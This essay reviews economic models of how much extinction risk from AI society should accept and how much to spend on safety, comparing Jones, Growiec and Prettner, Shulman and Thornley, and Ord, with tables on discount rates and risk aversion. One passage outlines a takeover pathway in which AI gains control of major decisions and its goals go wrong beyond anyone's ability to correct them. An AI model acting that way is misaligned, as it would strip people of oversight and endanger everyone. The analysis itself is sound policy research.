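In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. He starts with a model in which running the AI for a year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average American consumption of $40,000. The risk from one more year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% of six years' worth), which is less than the 10% gain, so people should run it. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

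How soon they reach that point depends on η:

| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises very slowly with wealth when η is 1 and almost in proportion to wealth when η is 2. Welfare also has a ceiling when η is above 1. With η at 2 and Jones's value of life, a year of infinite consumption would be only a sixth better than a year at today's standard of living.

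If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, each year of AI brings an expected loss worth 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so people should never switch it on, whatever their η. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". At η = 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% lowers the acceptable total risk from 33% to zero.

The answer also depends on whose consumption the analyst uses. With η at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the billions of people who consume less than about 86% of the American average should accept the gamble, at least for a short time.

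The discount rate does not affect the result of this model, because Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Both then change every future year in the same proportion, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

### A permanent rise in growth

Growth takes time, and the economy would also grow without AI. Jones's second model allows for both. The following example uses his utility function and value of a life-year, but the calculation is not in his paper. AI poses a single risk of extinction at the start, then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year forever if humanity survives. Population stays constant, and ρ excludes the risk from AI to avoid counting it twice.

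With today's consumption set at 1, yearly welfare is 6 + ln c when η is 1 and 7 − 1/c when η is 2. If consumption grows at rate g, total discounted welfare is

W = 6/ρ + g/ρ² when η = 1, and

W = 7/ρ − 1/(ρ + g) when η = 2.

The highest acceptable risk is 1 − W(2%)/W(10%), where the percentages are growth rates. The same method works for other values of η:

| η | Acceptable risk at ρ = 1.5% | Acceptable risk at ρ = 0.1% |
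|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.15% |

Lowering ρ raises the acceptable risk in the first row and reduces it in the others. With η at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so the welfare gain from faster growth increases every year without limit. A lower ρ gives more weight to distant years, when the benefit from AI is largest.

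With η at 2, the advantage of faster growth is largest after about 20 years and then shrinks, because an economy growing at 2% also approaches the ceiling on welfare. Even with no discounting, the total advantage is less than seven years of welfare at today's level. A low ρ therefore adds little to the gain from faster growth but greatly increases the loss from human extinction. The direction of ρ's effect reverses at an η of about 1.04, so results for η = 1 are a poor guide to values even slightly above it.

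Someone using Stern's values, a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 1, would accept a 75% chance of extinction, while someone using Nordhaus's would accept 4.3%. The parameters that supported drastic action on climate change therefore lead to accepting far more risk here. Keeping Stern's ρ but raising η to Dasgupta's proposed value of 3 reduces the acceptable chance to 0.15%.

When η is 2 or 3, switching between Nordhaus's ρ and Stern's changes the acceptable risk by a factor of eight to ten. Switching to Stern's values changed carbon prices by about the same factor. Raising η from 1 to 2 changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 10 with Nordhaus's ρ and 140 with Stern's.

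The 75% figure also requires the extra growth to last for ever. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, returns to Jones's first model, in which people run the AI for a limited time, and lets the economy grow at 2% whenever the AI is off. With η close to 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. The post uses a fairly high discount rate. At η = 1, the condition for stopping in this version is

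ln c = 2 − 0.02/ρ.

At Nordhaus's ρ, people should stop after about seven years, having accepted a total risk of 6.5%. At Stern's ρ, they should never start, because the future they would put at risk would get steadily richer even without AI. So even with η at 1, a low ρ favours the gamble only if AI permanently raises the growth rate.

### If AI also lengthens lives

Jones finds much higher acceptable risks if AI cures diseases as well as raising incomes. He supposes that AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With growth of 10%, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when η is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when η is 3. Jones describes longer lives and extinction as "in the same units", and an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer, whereas extra consumption does.

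Discounting future welfare less can raise or lower the acceptable risk of AI catastrophe, depending on whether AI brings medical advances that lengthen lives. Jones considers the extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately, with η at 2, and then discounts future welfare much less. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives don't get longer, but rises from 30% to 91% if they do.

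Part of that rise comes from people who would not otherwise exist. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and he counts everyone's welfare in the total. In a simpler example, he keeps the number of births each year constant, so doubling the length of life doubles the population. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would then accept a 50% risk of extinction to double the length of life.

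Setting births to zero in Jones's formula removes those extra people and leaves only the welfare of those now alive. With η at 2, the acceptable risks, again not Jones's own figures, are:

| What AI does | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth from 2% to 10% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Raises growth and halves the death rate | 25% | 48% |

For people who care only about the present generation, ρ makes little difference to the first row. Whether AI will lengthen lives matters far more. Jones halves the death rate as an illustration, not a forecast.

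Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, in which case they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question but test values of ρ from 0.2% to 5%. Without AI control of the economy, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. With it, growth is much faster, but there is a one-off chance that the AI has the wrong goals and humanity dies out at once. If growth rises to 30%, the acceptable risks are:

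| η | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

The effect of ρ reverses here too. But the acceptable risks are far smaller than they would be with Jones's value of life, and neither ρ nor η explains the gap. The risks are more than 50 times smaller when η is 1.5 and several thousand times smaller when η is 2.

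Jones chooses his utility function to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set welfare to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, far below today's. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption when η is 1, 430 years' when η is 1.5, and 47,000 years' when η is 2. At Jones's figure of $40,000 a year, the last value is almost $1.9 billion for one year of life.

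Their preferred case has a ρ of 3%, an η of 1.5 and growth of 30%. Substituting Jones's value of life, six years' consumption, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that society should refuse almost any extinction risk therefore depends heavily on a value of life far above anything economists infer from behaviour.

They also calculate what people would pay to remove a risk, using only η = 1. To eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction when growth is 30%, people would give up 81% of consumption every year forever at a ρ of 5%, 87.5% at 3% and 98% at 1%. For a smaller danger, a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the payment ranges from 18% at a ρ of 5% to 96% at 0.2%. A lower ρ raises the payment because, with η at 1, it gives great weight to a distant future of enormous wealth.

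### Late and lasting dangers

Discounting matters most when the danger comes late or never ends. Growiec and Prettner suppose that AI will certainly cause extinction after some number of years, and calculate how long the delay must be for the faster growth to outweigh the extinction. With η at 1.5 and growth of 30%, the required delay is 118 years at a ρ of 5%, 196 years at 3% and 3,567 years at 0.2%. In their model, certain extinction in T years is about as bad as a probability e^(−ρT) of immediate extinction, so a lower ρ requires a much longer delay to make that probability small enough.

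Suppose instead that AI creates a small extinction risk, m, every year, indefinitely. If m is much smaller than ρ, this reduces the future's value by a fraction of roughly m/ρ. The acceptable yearly risk is therefore about ρ times the acceptable one-off risk. When η is above 1, a low ρ also reduces the acceptable one-off risk, so it lowers the acceptable yearly risk through both factors.

In the example with growth rising from 2% to 10% and η at 2, the acceptable yearly hazard is 0.067% at Nordhaus's ρ and 0.0005% at Stern's. This 120-fold gap is far larger than the tenfold change in carbon prices. Growiec and Prettner find a similar pattern when the hazard rises with consumption up to a limit. With η at 1.5 and growth of 30%, the highest acceptable limit is 55 times as high at a ρ of 3% as at 0.2%. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the danger will pass before judging whether the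 Stern–Nordhaus dispute matters for AI.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. He also notes that Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of them.

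In his main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years. His other results change one assumption at a time:

| Change from the main case | Share of GDP to spend each year |
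|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs, the best amount was zero, essentially because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

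Jones uses a discount rate, ρ, of 1% a year throughout. Putting other values of ρ into his equation, with the value of a life held fixed, gives a budget of 15.3% of GDP at 1.5% and 16.8% at 0.1%. The choice of ρ therefore hardly affects the budget for people who count only their own lives and expect the danger within a decade.

A more serious problem with the 15.8% is that Jones appears, in the March 2025 draft, to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of ten. Spending that share of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and, in his model, removes two-thirds of the removable risk. He values removing all of that risk at only 0.6 years' GDP, so the benefit is about 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of the cost.

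If the same equation includes the cost in all ten years, the best amount to spend is zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Counting one future generation justifies spending about 5% a year even when the risk is 1%. Heavy spending can therefore still be worthwhile, but only if the risk is larger, the spending is more effective or later generations are given some weight.

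### The spread in expert probabilities

Estimates of the risk differ far more than economists' values for ρ. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers in a study published in 2024 and cited by Jones. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean estimates were above 10%.

Growiec and Prettner (April 2026) collect individual estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe from a website run by the campaign group PauseAI. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, puts the risk below 0.01%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given figures of 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, puts it above 95%.

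In March 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an average probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. That average may be too low, because forecasters can't earn points for correctly predicting extinction.

Hinton's estimate is about 130 times the superforecasters'. If a safety programme removes a fixed share of the risk, its value differs by the same factor. These estimates are informal, and part of the spread arises because they do not all refer to the same event or period. The spread is still much wider than the eightfold difference that ρ makes to the acceptable one-off risk when η is 2.

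A small difference in ρ can still change a decision. In the example of permanently faster growth with η at 2, someone who puts the risk at 3% should go ahead if she uses Nordhaus's ρ but refuse if she uses Stern's. The choice between them makes no difference at a risk of 0.38%, where she should go ahead, or at 10%, where she should refuse. If η is 1 and the risk is 50%, she should go ahead only if she uses Stern's ρ.

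Such comparisons need the probability of extinction if society goes ahead, but many published estimates also include the chance that the dangerous technology never arrives. Growiec and Prettner divide the path to extinction into steps: highly capable AI arrives, it takes control of major decisions, and its goals are either wrong from the start or go wrong later without anyone being able to correct them. In one of their illustrative scenarios, each of these four possibilities has a probability of 50%, which gives a total extinction risk of 19% but a risk of 75% once AI has taken control. In another, the total risk is 15%, but the risk once AI has taken control is only 19%. Someone deciding whether to hand control to AI should treat these two scenarios very differently.

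### Counting only people alive today

One way to avoid the dispute over discounting is to leave future generations out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing disasters even if future generations do not matter. Arguments from the value of future lives can justify almost unlimited sacrifices today, and Shulman and Thornley doubt that voters would accept those sacrifices. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use, people would pay only for what they want.

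Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use estimates by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% a decade. They propose a ten-year programme against all three that would cost less than $400 billion and, they claim, lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

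At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to Americans alive today, but the programme still passes a cost-benefit test.

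The 7% rate comes from government practice. If only ρ applies to lives, as argued earlier, 7% is too high for them, which makes the test demanding. The benefit would be $1.1 trillion at Stern's 1.4% and about $740 billion at Nordhaus's 5.5%, so the choice between them cannot reverse the result.

Whether the spending passes a cost-benefit test can depend on how much it is assumed to reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that a $400 billion programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but concede that they have not fully defended this figure. They ask readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world, all consistent with present evidence, and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. In Jones's main case, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would lower the risk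 from AI by only about 0.005 points. With an effect that small, Shulman and Thornley's programme would be worth about $32 billion at a 7% discount rate and $62 billion with no discounting, so it would fail a cost-benefit test at any discount rate. The comparison is rough because Shulman and Thornley also include pandemics and nuclear war, and neither estimate of the effect comes from measurement.

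Very little of the programme concerns AI. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the money goes to preventing pandemics, so a favourable result for the whole programme does not show that the AI portion is worthwhile. On their 7% calculation, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the spending would achieve it.

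Leaving out later generations also excludes what many people consider the worst part of extinction. Shulman and Thornley reply that the best measures for protecting people now are often the best for preventing extinction too, and that further spending soon achieves much less. Their main exception is refuges, which could help a few survivors rebuild civilisation but would save hardly anyone else. They would fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

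Their reply concerns spending on safety, not whether to develop AI in the first place. People who consider only their own welfare have good reason to pay for protection, but they would also get most of the benefit if AI doubled their life expectancy. In Jones's model with longer lives, they would accept an extinction risk of 25% at Nordhaus's ρ and 48% at Stern's. An argument for safety spending that ignores later generations can therefore be consistent with taking large risks with their existence.

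### Comparisons that hold at any discount rate

Ord keeps future generations in the calculation and looks for choices on which people with different values of ρ must agree. Jones's first model led him to the idea, since ρ cancels there. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, shows that it also cancels under much more general conditions. Suppose a technology would multiply everyone's well-being by k in every future year, but humanity survives its development only with probability s. If V is the discounted value of the future without the technology, developing it has an expected value of s × k × V. This is better than V whenever

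s > 1/k.

V appears on both sides, so its size does not affect the result. The result holds for any pattern of discounting, population growth or later extinction risk, provided the total is finite and the technology changes none of these. It also holds whether the analyst adds up everyone's well-being or averages it within each year.

Under the formula, a technology that would double the quality of life for ever would be worth a 50% risk of extinction, and a tenfold improvement would be worth a 90% risk. Ord finds this somewhat disconcerting, but notes that a large benefit does not justify a large risk if there is a safer way to get it. A person dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a shop nearby sells one for a dollar.

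With this formula, the disagreement is about k instead of ρ. With Jones's value of life and an η of 2, even infinite consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, so the greatest acceptable risk is 14%. If η is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and neither does k. k also depends on where the zero point of the welfare scale is set, which is disputed.

Permanently faster growth does not satisfy Ord's condition either, because it improves some years much more than others. That is why the acceptable risk in the example of growth rising from 2% to 10% depended on ρ. The condition also fails if AI lengthens lives enough to change the population's size. Ord's result is most useful for a single lasting improvement in living standards, but many economists expect AI to keep raising the growth rate.

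Ord acknowledges that discounting matters again when the choice is between developing AI now and developing it later but more safely. The same example can be used to estimate roughly how much, if society can delay the period of 10% growth by one year and grow at 2% during that year. With η at 2, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by at least about 0.15 percentage points at Nordhaus's ρ, but only 0.011 points at Stern's. With η at 1, the figures are 0.63 and 0.075 points. Stern's lower ρ therefore favours waiting in both cases, because it reduces the required gain in safety by a factor of 8 to 13.

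Delaying AI does more harm to people alive now if AI would bring medical progress. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of them. Someone who counts only those people should accept the delay only if it lowers the extinction risk by at least half a percentage point, whichever value of ρ she uses.
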